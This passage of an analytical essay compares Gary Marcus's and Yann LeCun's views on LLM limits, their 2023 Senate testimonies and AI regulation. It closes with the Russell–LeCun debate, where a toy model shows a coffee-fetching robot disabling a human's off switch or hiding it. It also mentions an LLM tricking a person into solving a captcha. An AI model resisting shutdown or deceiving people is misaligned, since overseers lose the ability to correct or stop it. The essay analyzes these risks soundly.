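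The paper proposed a research program, and LeCun did not yet have a finished agent with the abilities he thought LLMs lacked. He told ZDNET that joint embedding worked well for recognizing images but was hard to extend to world models, and that his team might meet obstacles it could not overcome. In *Yann LeCun has a bold new vision for the future of AI*, Heikkilä and Heaven (2022) wrote that he had pulled together old ideas and raised as many questions as he answered.

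### Do errors compound?

LeCun's complaint about LLMs follows from this design. An LLM picks one token after another and does not, by itself, compare whole answers and search for the best. In talks from 2023 onward he added an argument from arithmetic. Let e be the chance that any given token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

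P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is about 37% at 100 tokens and about 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun concluded that the problem is inherent in token-by-token generation and that developers cannot fix it without changing the design.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on its assumptions, and one of them, that errors are independent, is false. A model is far more likely to make a mistake on an obscure birthday than on the word "the", and one error tends to lead to others. If one answer in ten has mistakes in 10% of its tokens and the other nine have none, the average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of the answers are flawless, however long they are.

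The value of e matters just as much. Many departures from the best wording are harmless, because a sentence usually has several good continuations. LeCun's definition does not count these as errors, since they stay within the set of correct answers, so e may be much smaller than 1%. If e were about 0.07%, half of all 1,000-token answers would be correct. Only tests of actual models can establish the value of e.

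Models can also correct their mistakes. Suppose that a model whose answer has gone wrong has a 5% chance, at each further token, of getting back on track. With e still at 1%, the share of answers on track approaches 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or about 83%, rather than zero as the answers get longer. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a modest ability to recover can keep most long answers on track. It would not help an agent that has already deleted a database by mistake, because some actions cannot be undone.

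The argument is therefore a fair warning about long chains of steps in which nobody checks the work and one slip ruins the result, but it does not prove that LLMs must fail at long tasks. LeCun has described systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them. In the conversation with Manyika, he called this a primitive form of search and said such systems are no longer pure LLMs. On that definition, his argument holds only for pure LLMs, a narrower class of system than the products companies sell.

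He made another complaint in the same conversation that sounds much more like Marcus. He said that experts can train a model to answer common questions, but there are always rare ones they did not cover, and on those a system that seemed brilliant looks stupid. Marcus had been describing a similar failure outside the training distribution since the 1990s.

### Who said it first?

The ZDNET interview astonished Marcus. LeCun had said that current methods were "necessary but not sufficient", that AI systems needed to reason, and that they had less common sense than a cat. The next day Marcus published seven comparisons between LeCun's remarks and his own earlier work, most of it from the 2018 paper that LeCun had called "mostly wrong". LeCun had said that the field had built a ladder when it wanted to go to the moon. Marcus had written in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that a better ladder doesn't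 necessarily get you to the moon. Marcus wanted credit, but he did not accuse LeCun of plagiarism and thought LeCun had probably reached his conclusions honestly.

The ladder is one of the weaker comparisons. Marcus had introduced it as a paraphrase of an old parable, and Browning and LeCun had cited a similar adage about climbing trees to reach the moon, so neither man could claim the image as his own. The comparison on language models is stronger. Marcus criticized GPT-2 in 2019 for lacking a representation of how events unfold, and LeCun dismissed him at the time. In a second *Noema* essay in 2022, Browning and LeCun wrote, without crediting Marcus, that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

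LeCun defended himself by telling ZDNET that he was "not claiming any priority" on most of the paper, and that he had argued for seven or eight years that supervised and reinforcement learning were insufficient. He also thought that an idea was only the beginning of a contribution, because someone still had to make it work on a toy problem and then a real one, explain why it worked, and put it to use. He was chiefly replying to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who says he published many of the paper's ideas from 1990 onward. Schmidhuber answered that inventors deserve credit for inventing and popularizers for popularizing, and that LeCun had in fact listed "main original contributions".

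LeCun weakened his position by adding that Marcus had "never contributed anything to AI" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on the subject, which was false. Marcus sent ZDNET a list of five peer-reviewed articles, which the site added to the interview. In October Marcus gave ZDNET his own account, which Hi-Network's *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022) reprinted under a headline that described LeCun as finally coming around. In it, Marcus said that LeCun, who had told him to offer alternatives, had no working one either.

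The quarrel resumed in 2024, when LeCun asked on LinkedIn which of Marcus's ideas he was supposed to have taken up. Marcus replied in *Open letter responding to Yann LeCun* with a list that included the limits of LLMs, world models and common sense. He brought up the built-in modules again, and wrote that the two of them "should be allies".

By November 2025 Marcus's tone had hardened. After *The Wall Street Journal* profiled LeCun as a lone dissenter from the industry's faith in LLMs, Marcus accused him of "plagiarism of ideas" in *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*. Marcus's own evidence makes it hard to credit either man with the ideas, since he traced world models to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s and Schmidhuber's in 1990, and common sense in AI to John McCarthy in the late 1950s. But Marcus does seem to have doubted LLMs well before LeCun did, and LeCun seldom if ever acknowledged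 it. Two months later, in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus largely took LeCun's side over his departure from Meta but doubted that LeCun's new company would succeed.

Marcus and LeCun still disagree about how much to build in, though their dispute over who had the ideas first can make their views look more alike than they are. According to Scientific American, LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. If JEPA succeeded without explicit symbols, that would confirm Marcus's doubts about LLMs but count against his remedy.

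### Galactica and ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists. Meta had trained it on scientific papers and reference works, and it could write an article with references on request. Users soon found that it would also write such articles about nonsense. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days.

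LeCun blamed people who had casually misused the Galactica demonstration, and regretted that others could no longer try it. He saw the model as an aid for writers who would check its output. Marcus blamed the model, because invented findings in the format of a real paper can mislead people even when nobody intends it. The argument grew so bitter that, by Marcus's account, there was brief talk of libel suits.

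ChatGPT had the same tendency to make things up, but the public embraced it. LeCun then began to criticize LLMs more harshly. In September he had said they might be one component of an intelligent system. After ChatGPT he called them an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. By April 2024, according to The Next Web (2024), he was also calling them "a distraction, a dead end", though he still considered them useful.

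Marcus suspects that wounded pride contributed to LeCun's change of mind. He says that LeCun was praising Meta's language models as late as November 2022 and fully changed his mind only when Galactica failed and OpenAI succeeded. The timing fits the change of tone, but LeCun had published his objections months before either event, and he could consistently praise a model as a tool while doubting that it would lead to human-level AI. He did not soften his criticism after leaving Meta. At Brown University in April 2026, he dismissed the industry's bet that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). By then he had a new interest in saying so, since AMI Labs had raised over $1 billion to pursue the alternative.

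The two men had already responded differently to the same shortcoming in driverless cars. In his Nautilus essay, Marcus described a Tesla that failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign in the road, and he repeated his warning about relying on deep learning where errors can kill. LeCun agreed that the cars lacked common sense, but he told ZDNET that engineers could probably make them fully autonomous by mapping the world in detail and writing special rules for unusual situations. He thought the result would be somewhat brittle but perhaps reliable enough to put on the road.

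## 2023: two testimonies to the US Senate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. Marcus signed the letter. LeCun did not, and he wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with its premise.

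On 18 April Marcus and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford University, made a longer-term proposal in *The Economist*. They called for a neutral international agency for AI, in which governments, companies, nonprofits and academics would look for technical and political ways to keep the technology safe. Marcus presented the idea to the Senate a month later. At the same hearing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*.

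### Marcus's warnings

Marcus testified on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law, with Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Blumenthal opened with a recorded speech in what sounded like his own voice. ChatGPT had written the text and voice-cloning software had produced the audio, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing.

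Marcus had a similar example, a news story written by GPT-4 about leaked documents suggesting that extraterrestrials secretly manipulated the Senate. CMSWire's *OpenAI CEO Testifies on AI Safety and Ethics at US Senate Hearing* reports that he opened his testimony with it. The transcript of his spoken remarks doesn't include the story, so he may have used it only in his written statement. Few people would believe it, but GPT-4 could write a more plausible story about an election or a company just as fast.

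Marcus began his list of harms with deliberate deception. He said that outsiders would use the new systems to influence American elections, and that insiders would use them to manipulate markets and politics. He added that chatbots might also change people's opinions without anyone intending it. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about elections, Marcus cited a study, not yet peer-reviewed, that found that conversations with an opinionated language model changed users' views. He said that a model's leanings depend on its training data, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 had been trained on.

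He blamed other harms on the systems' unreliability. A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. A lawyer had told Marcus that defendants were starting to dismiss genuine evidence as invented, which becomes easier as fakes become common. A chatbot based on an open-source model seemed to have played a part in a suicide. It had asked the user, "why didn't you do it earlier?", and had never suggested seeking human help. Another system, which its maker had released to millions of children, had coached a user who claimed to be 13 on how to deceive her parents so she could travel with a 31-year-old man.

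These were single cases, and Marcus gave no figures for how often such things happened. They show that companies had released products capable of serious mistakes, but we can't judge from them how much harm the products did overall. Marcus did not claim to know, and had begun by saying that the balance of benefits and risks was still uncertain.

Soon after GPT-4 came out, programmers outside OpenAI built AutoGPT, an open-source agent that could use the internet and write computer code. Marcus told the senators that it might have "drastic and difficult to predict security consequences". In an appendix to his written testimony, he acknowledged that the autonomous agents of the time were ineffective. This did not reassure him, because he expected other people to improve them, and he asked what future versions would be able to do.

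Marcus described the situation as a "perfect storm" of corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, lack of adequate regulation and inherent unreliability. Only unreliability is a property of the technology. A chatbot that makes things up does little damage inside a laboratory, and a government can restrict its release or hold its maker responsible before engineers learn to make it reliable.

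Corporate irresponsibility was the condition that Altman had most reason to dispute. Marcus recalled that OpenAI had begun with a promise to benefit humanity without having to make money, and said that seven years later it was largely beholden to Microsoft. He thought competition between search engines had also pushed Google's parent company, Alphabet, to rush out products and give safety less weight. Altman replied to concerns about safety by describing more than six months of tests on GPT-4, some by outside experts. Marcus objected that the public had to trust companies that had a great deal of money at stake.

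None of this required human-level AI, which Marcus thought was far away. He told the senators that in 20 years people would look back on the AI of 2023 as unreliable, weak at reasoning and unable to plan properly. He said AGI might be 50 years away and expected it to replace a large share of human jobs. According to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, he also said that machines could not yet improve themselves and that "we might not ever want to go there".

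Marcus wanted the senators to hear about greater fears than unemployment. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and asked him about his biggest nightmare. When Altman talked about jobs, Marcus told the senators that he did not think this was Altman's worst fear and that they should find out what was. Altman answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but did not say how.

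### Reviews, recalls and licenses

Marcus made two main proposals in his opening statement. He wanted independent scientists to put AI systems through a "clinical trial-like safety evaluation", a phrase he also used in *TIME*, before companies released them widely, and he called this a "vital first step". He also said that the world might eventually need something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but for AI safety. He did not ask for licenses in this statement or explain what would happen to a system that failed its evaluation.

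When Senator Dick Durbin asked which existing agency could deal with the problem, Marcus said that several could help, including the Federal Trade Commission, but that the United States probably needed a new cabinet-level organization. He argued that AI posed many different risks and was changing quickly, so he wanted one body with technical experts whose full-time job was to follow it and coordinate the government's response.

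Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. Marcus gave him three:

- a safety review before widespread deployment, like those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale;
- a "nimble monitoring agency" that would follow products after their release and have the authority to "call things back";
- public money for research into AI that can reason about its own conduct, because he thought current systems were bad at behaving ethically and honestly.

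Kennedy said he was not sure he agreed with the first. Senator Mazie Hirono later asked what a licensing scheme might look like, and Marcus referred again to the FDA. He said a company would have to present a safety case, explaining why its product's benefits outweighed the harms, "in order to get that license". Outside scientists would judge whether the company had dealt with the risks. By the end of this exchange, Marcus had clearly supported requiring a license to release AI products, although he said twice that he was not an expert on designing the agency.

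Altman also wanted licenses, but for different systems. He proposed a threshold based on the computing power used in training or, preferably, on dangerous abilities such as helping to create new biological agents. He told Hirono that the scheme was meant for more powerful models on the way to AGI, not present ones. Marcus's review would depend more on the number of users, because "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it" if a company introduces a product to a hundred million people. A mediocre chatbot with a huge audience could therefore need a review under Marcus's scheme but no license under Altman's. Montgomery preferred to regulate risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

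Marcus's plan would be difficult to apply to AutoGPT, which he gave Hirono as an example. He said an outside agency should be satisfied with a product's cybersecurity before its release. But a programmer can post open-source software before it has any users, and other people can copy and improve it. A regulator would have to decide when such a program had become widespread and who was responsible for licensing it. Marcus did not discuss these questions at the hearing.

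Marcus expanded his proposals on 13 June in his written *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). He called for the licensing and watermarking of all deployed generative AI systems, meaning those that produce text, images or other content, so that investigators could trace harms. A license for this purpose resembles car registration, which helps the police identify a car's owner. The license he had described to Hirono was closer to the approval of a medicine, which a regulator can refuse. Marcus seems to have wanted both kinds of license, but he used the same word for them and did not explain how they would work together.

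In his written answers, Marcus described the approval process in more detail. Companies would submit a safety case before a large release, and outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards, as reviewers of a scientific paper do. Small releases for research would need little more than a simple registration. He did not mention recalls by name this time, but he asked for audits after release, government support to make companies comply, and a national agency with the power to act quickly on new risks. He also wanted companies to be held responsible for some harms that other people caused with their tools, such as the mass production of misinformation.

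Besides safety reviews, he recommended that developers train on copyrighted work only with the owner's permission, and pay for it. He proposed that after about three years, systems that could not identify and compensate their sources should lose legal access to such work. He saw no immediate way to guarantee that chatbots were safe for teenagers, and suggested that governments consider an age limit.

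Marcus was much less definite about international control. When Durbin asked how a world body could get authority over every country, he said the question was probably above his pay grade. He argued that companies might support such a body because training models is expensive and uses a lot of energy, and no company would want to train a different model for each of 190 countries. Altman agreed that the world needed common controls and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

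These proposals describe different institutions. CERN conducts research, the atomic energy agency checks whether countries keep their commitments, and the global agency Marcus described in his written answers would coordinate policy. He had told Senator Christopher Coons that the United Nations and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, should take part, but that he was not qualified to say what the right model was.

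### LeCun's case for openness

LeCun testified as Meta's chief AI scientist before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023. The hearing was about national security, and much of it concerned China, military decisions and the work of intelligence analysts. The other witnesses were Benjamin Jensen, a specialist in military strategy, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology. No senator asked LeCun directly about licenses, so his silence on them is weak evidence of what he thought.

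In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI. He argued that companies could begin to address both by sharing their current technology. Outsiders could test an open model for weaknesses and help fix them, and small companies and universities could build on a model they could not afford to train. LeCun compared this to the internet, much of which runs on free software such as the Linux operating system. He expected an open model to become an industry standard on which many companies would build products.

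LeCun wrote that both open and proprietary models had a role and that not every model "can or should be open sourced". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether he wanted the law to require openness, he said no, but added that the law should not regulate openness "out of existence" either, according to the official record, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2024).

The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, worried that publishing a model's weights, or trained parameters, would help foreign governments as well as American start-ups. LeCun argued in his statement that by sharing its tools the United States would improve them faster than its adversaries could obtain the models and build on them. Ding accepted the case for openness in basic technical standards but was less convinced that it was the best way to reduce harm from powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which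 the company keeps the model on its own computers and lets outside developers send it requests. OpenAI can then set rules and refuse service to users who break them.

LeCun and Ding were partly discussing different risks. The United States could stay ahead of China in AI and still publish a model that helped a hostile intelligence service or a criminal. LeCun's comparison with the internet supports his claim that open software spreads quickly and attracts people who improve it, but it is less useful for judging how dangerous a particular model would be if someone misused it.

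On safety, LeCun conceded that people would use AI for bad ends, including scams and misinformation, and that companies had to build and deploy it responsibly. He saw an "urgent need" for governments, especially democracies, to agree on common standards for transparency, reducing risk, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. He also praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House that summer, which included testing their systems before release, partly with outside experts. Marcus had asked for something similar in May, but he wanted the government to be able to enforce it.

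LeCun agreed with much of what Marcus had said about the technology. He admitted that the success of LLMs had surprised him, but repeated his doubts about their reasoning. He told the senators LLMs were too unreliable for military applications because they could not plan. Jensen disagreed, and said even basic models could help officers retrieve information and think through a problem. LeCun thought planning systems of the kind he had proposed in 2022 would probably arrive within a decade. He believed they would be smarter than LLMs, and easier to control because of their built-in guardrails.

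LeCun's main fear about AI assistants was that one company might own them. He told Senator Ossoff that in a decade or two everyone might have an assistant, possibly smarter than its user, and that all their digital information would pass through it. He said such a system would become a store of all human knowledge and would be "too dangerous" to leave in private hands. He wanted people around the world to contribute to it, as they do to Wikipedia, so that it would work in their languages and reflect their cultures.

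### Misinformation and watermarks

Warner thought the most immediate threats were to public trust in elections and financial markets, two of the dangers Marcus had raised in May. LeCun replied that the main difficulty with misinformation was its spread rather than its creation, citing Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. He described AI as "the countermeasure against AI attacks". Social networks already used it to remove terrorist propaganda and harmful falsehoods, and LeCun argued that people with good intentions had more resources than those with bad ones.

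If this is right, a flood of easily produced lies matters less than Marcus feared, as long as the networks can stop most of them from spreading. But LeCun was speaking as an executive of the company that owns Facebook, and Warner did not share his confidence in how social networks had handled such problems. LeCun's answer also leaves out Marcus's concern that a chatbot could influence a user in a private conversation, which the filters on social networks would not catch.

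Marcus and LeCun came closer to agreeing on watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify content as the work of AI. Marcus had called for them in June. In September Senator Angus King asked LeCun whether they were feasible. LeCun said they were feasible for images, video and audio, provided the whole industry adopted one standard. A picture can contain a signal that a computer can detect but people do not notice, while text offers few places to hide one. Researchers had tried changing how often a model used certain words, but LeCun called the results "very far from perfect". He concluded that the person who posts a text should be responsible for it.

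LeCun's answer exposes a weakness in Marcus's proposal to watermark all generative systems, because the false articles and invented accusations Marcus described were text. LeCun acknowledged that watermarks on pictures would also fail whenever someone used software that did not follow the standard.

### Who decides on a release

Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether Meta or any other developer could judge if it was a good idea to release a system. LeCun answered by describing how Meta had released Llama, its family of language models. In February 2023, Meta published the first version's code, which he said was simple and not very original. It gave the weights, which were expensive to produce, only to researchers it had vetted, and did not allow commercial use. He added that open language models had been available for three years and that the feared harm had not occurred.

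Meta released Llama 2 more freely in July, after what LeCun called a "very thorough process". Meta's staff removed the most toxic material from the training data. A group separate from the model's builders spent thousands of hours trying to provoke dangerous answers, and friendly hackers tested the model at the DefCon security conference. Meta corrected the faults they found and offered rewards to people who reported more.

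These were real precautions, but Meta designed them, carried out most of them and decided when they were sufficient. LeCun also did not mention that the first Llama's weights had leaked onto the public internet about a week after their release, despite the vetting. The leak shows how little control a developer has once copies of the weights leave its computers, though it does not show that Llama caused serious harm.

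Marcus's plan for recalls has the same problem. If a regulator found a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI could withdraw or change the model, because it runs on computers OpenAI controls. Meta could publish a safer version of Llama 2, but it could not make people delete the copies they already had. A review before release would therefore matter more for open weights than for a chatbot a company can switch off, though neither man drew this conclusion in his testimony.

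Warner finally asked whether companies alone should decide if their models were safe. LeCun replied, "that's why we have regulations", and gave driving assistance for cars and software that analyzes medical images as examples of products that governments should regulate when they come to market. Warner took him to mean that some advance clearance might be necessary but most decisions should stay with the companies. Jensen went further and suggested something like the FDA for AI, much as Marcus had in May. Ding wanted outside researchers to study powerful models at several stages of their training.

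LeCun thus accepted rules for products but treated the models underneath them as infrastructure, which he said was not very useful until adapted for a particular purpose. ChatGPT is hard to classify this way because it is both a general-purpose system and a finished product that OpenAI sells to the public. LeCun's principle could allow a safety review of ChatGPT while leaving Llama's weights unregulated, though he did not say whether he would support such a review.

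LeCun told Senator Ron Wyden that he agreed with the principles behind a bill to make companies test their AI for harmful bias, and he said the European Union's draft law contained some good ideas, but he did not claim to know either in detail. He was more definite about research. When Senator Jerry Moran asked how the government could help, LeCun said computing power for academic scientists was probably the best use of public money. Marcus also wanted the government to fund research, particularly on making AI more trustworthy.

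The table compares what the two men told the Senate in 2023, with the pause letter added under research.

| Issue | Marcus | LeCun | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present harm** | Deception and unreliable answers already do harm and threaten democracy | People will misuse AI, but AI is also the best defense | Partial: both expect misuse and call LLMs unreliable |
| **Future harm** | AGI may be 50 years away; it will replace many jobs, and self-improving machines may be unwise | Later systems will be easier to control; the danger is private ownership of the AI everyone relies on | Little, except that human-level AI is not close |
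| **Research** | Fund work on trustworthy AI; light rules for small research releases; signed the pause letter | Share research freely; give academics computing power; did not sign the letter | Yes on public funding, no on a pause |
| **Products** | Outside safety review before any wide release, then audits and recalls | Regulate products that come to market, such as medical software | Partial: both accept regulation, but Marcus wants much more |
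| **Open weights** | No separate policy, but wants licenses for all deployed generative systems | Allow them without requiring them; not every model should be open | Unclear, since Marcus did not address the question directly |
| **National agency** | Yes, probably at cabinet level | Took no position | None stated |
| **International body** | Yes: a global agency, and perhaps a laboratory like CERN | Common standards among governments; proposed no new body | Partial: both want countries to coordinate |

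## Why the same doubt led to opposite conclusions

In 2023, Marcus and LeCun both told the Senate that LLMs reason badly and make things up. That alone doesn't imply any policy, so each man relies on other premises to reach his conclusion about regulation, and most of their disagreement is about those premises.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun has made his case in scattered essays, talks, interviews and Facebook threads. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

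1. LLMs cannot plan and do not understand the physical world.
2. Better systems will come gradually, and engineers will make them safer along the way.
3. A wish to dominate does not follow from intelligence.
4. Engineers can give objective-driven systems, which plan toward goals that people set, safety constraints that the systems cannot break.
5. Therefore it is premature to regulate AI research and development.

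The first claim sums up the case LeCun had made against LLMs since 2022. In slides for a talk at Harvard, he pointed out that any house cat can plan complex actions and any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one attempt (LeCun, 2024). He supports the second claim with a comparison to turbojets, recorded in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He argues that nobody in 1920 could have explained how to make turbojets safe, and that engineers later made them safe by repeated refinement.

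The third claim comes from LeCun's 2019 essay with Anthony Zador in Scientific American, which traced the human drive to dominate to evolution. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence is a means to a goal that has to come from somewhere else.

LeCun's claim about constraints is the most ambitious. His Harvard slides call for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He repeated the idea in early 2026 in a reply to Yoshua Bengio, copied on a personal blog in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom (2026)*. Bengio had proposed making advanced AI more like a predictive model, without goals of its own. LeCun instead wanted a machine that can only pursue the goals people give it, within the limits they set.

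In a 2023 interview with the *Financial Times*, summarized by Gizmodo, LeCun compared regulating AI at that time to regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, about 15 years before the first jet flew. He repeated the comparison in June 2026. He was referring to the regulation of research and development in particular. He told *Wired* that AI tools used in an industry would have to follow that industry's existing rules, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. He also thought early rules would do damage. In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he warned of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

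The jet comparison assumes that the dangerous kind of AI does not exist yet, so it works less well for AI that people already use. Propeller planes were already crashing when the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, which had the government license pilots and certify aircraft. Nobody needed to understand jet engines to write that law. LeCun might accept a similar law for AI products. The comparison supports only his narrower point that governments should not write rules for machines nobody has designed.

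LeCun's doubts about LLMs give this argument limited support, because they only postpone the danger. He told *Wired* that AI would eventually be smarter than people. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably from something other than LLMs. Governments could easily spend that long negotiating a treaty. His long-term argument therefore depends on his claim that people will be able to control the machines that replace LLMs.

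In his reply to Bengio, LeCun called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He does not claim that people can control them. He is calm about LLMs because he thinks they are too weak to threaten anyone on a large scale, and he expects their successors to obey. But LLM agents might become strong enough to do serious damage before anyone has built those successors, and in that case his argument depends entirely on his doubts about capability. The agent incidents of 2026 made this gap in his argument harder to ignore.

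### Marcus's argument

Marcus explained his side in March 2023, in the week of the pause letter. He had publicly backed Geoffrey Hinton's new worries about AI, and some readers wondered whether he had changed his mind about LLMs. Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), answered that he had not. He still agreed with LeCun that LLMs were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he did not see machines that rapidly improve themselves as an immediate possibility. What worried him in the near term was "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but in very wide use. His argument has three premises:

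1. Current AI models are unreliable.
2. Companies are releasing them to huge numbers of people and connecting them to other software.
3. How much harm a system can do depends more on what people give it power over than on how intelligent it is.
4. Therefore outside experts should review a system before its wide release.

Marcus illustrated the third premise with a person of modest intelligence who gets hold of the nuclear codes and could destroy the world. For the second, he cited Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. He also mentioned an OpenAI test in which an LLM had tricked a human into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just warned that criminals could use LLMs to write more fraudulent messages, make them more convincing, and imitate particular people's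 style.

Marcus's argument depends mostly on the premise about power, which lets him argue that AI is dangerous without predicting AGI. His low opinion of LLMs would be a reason to relax if harm depended mainly on intelligence. But if harm depends mainly on access, a company can make a model more dangerous without improving it, by connecting it to a bank account or a hospital's records.

The step to Marcus's conclusion, that AI products should be reviewed before release, is weaker. The essay does not call for such a review, which he proposed to the Senate seven weeks later. Unreliable products in wide use give a government reason to act, but it could rely on lawsuits, inspections or fines instead of a review. To justify reviewing products before release, Marcus also has to show that companies will not check them well enough and that fixing problems afterward is too late. His "perfect storm"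 speech to the senators was partly an attempt to show this.

The essay also doesn't distinguish between honest people relying on bad answers and criminals misusing the models, though unreliability affects these two dangers differently. A scammer can tolerate an unreliable model, because if he sends 1,000 messages and each has a 1% chance of working, he can expect about ten victims. But a model that often makes mistakes may be of little use to a terrorist who needs dozens of correct steps in a row to make a pathogen. When Marcus wrote that LLMs, perhaps together with mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or the release of pathogens worse than Covid-19, he was assuming either more capable models or a long chain of human mistakes. He admitted that nobody knew how likely such outcomes were.

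Marcus also has a long-term argument, which includes a modest forecast. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a reply to a technology journalist, he wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from LLMs but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong justified preparing immediately. He was not predicting doom, and at the end of May 2023 he did not sign a statement by AI researchers and executives about the "risk of extinction", according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023).

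### Two ways to estimate harm

The effect of doubting LLMs depends on what kind of harm a person is trying to estimate. For everyday harm, a simple estimate multiplies the number of uses by the rate of dangerous errors:

dangerous answers = questions × error rate

Suppose people ask a chatbot 10 million medical questions a day, and 1% of its answers are dangerous. That makes 100,000 dangerous answers a day. The developer then halves the error rate to 0.5%, but the chatbot becomes more popular and people ask it 50 million questions a day. Each answer is now less likely to be dangerous, but the chatbot gives 250,000 dangerous answers a day. To stay at 100,000, the developer would have had to cut the error rate to 0.2%.

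These figures are invented, and many people who got a dangerous answer would ignore it or ask a doctor. If one dangerous answer in 1,000 caused serious harm, the number of people harmed each day would rise from 100 to 250. A full account would also have to include the people helped by good answers, who might far outnumber those harmed. The example can't settle whether the chatbot is worth having, but it shows how total harm can grow while the technology improves, regardless of when AGI arrives.

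An estimate of catastrophe looks different. Several things all have to happen, so their probabilities multiply:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(loss of control, given such AI) × P(catastrophe, given loss of control)

If the three probabilities are 50%, 20% and 10%, again invented, multiplying them gives 1%. Someone who doubts that very capable AI will arrive in the period might put the first at 5% instead, which lowers the result to 0.1%.

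A low opinion of LLMs therefore pushes the two estimates in opposite directions. Someone who thinks the models are worse than their makers claim will use a higher error rate in the first calculation and a lower chance of very capable AI in the second. Marcus mostly does the first calculation, while people who ask LeCun about extinction are asking him to do the second. This explains much of why they disagree about the danger despite having the same view of the technology.

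This does not fully explain their opposite conclusions, because LeCun's doubts about chatbots support his conclusion only in the short term. If human-level AI is only a decade or so away, the first factor in the second calculation is large over any long period. For the risk to be low, the other two factors must be very small, and LeCun's reasons for thinking they are have nothing to do with the failings of chatbots.

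### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell argued against those reasons in a Facebook thread in 2019, after LeCun posted the *Scientific American* essay. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

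Russell's example was a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance of switching the robot off first, and the robot can press a button that disables the human. Call the chance of being switched off q and the reward for coffee 1. If pressing the button costs nothing, the robot's expected rewards are

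leave the human alone: 1 − q

press the button: 1

Pressing is better whenever q is above zero. The robot presses the button because it can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish to dominate. If Russell is right, almost any goal can give a machine a reason to survive, so LeCun and Zador's point about evolution, though true, doesn't help them much.

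LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to leave out safeguards. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. In the toy model, the designer could add a safeguard by subtracting a penalty c from the robot's reward for pressing the button. Pressing would then be worth 1 − c, and the robot would leave the human alone as long as c is greater than q.

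The penalty works for the button, but it doesn't stop the robot from locking the door, hiding the switch or talking the human into leaving. Zador unintentionally gave another example when, defending LeCun, he suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that researchers were also trying to prevent machines that nobody could switch off. He doubted that designers could work out the right objective in advance and build it in. He preferred machines that remain uncertain about what people want and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear to them.

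LeCun also said that a robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of tasks that end, but another participant had already given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that never ends. As a further safeguard, LeCun proposed building a second machine designed only to stop the first. He thought a specialized machine would always beat a general one with similar computing power. Bengio pointed out that such a machine might have faulty objectives too.

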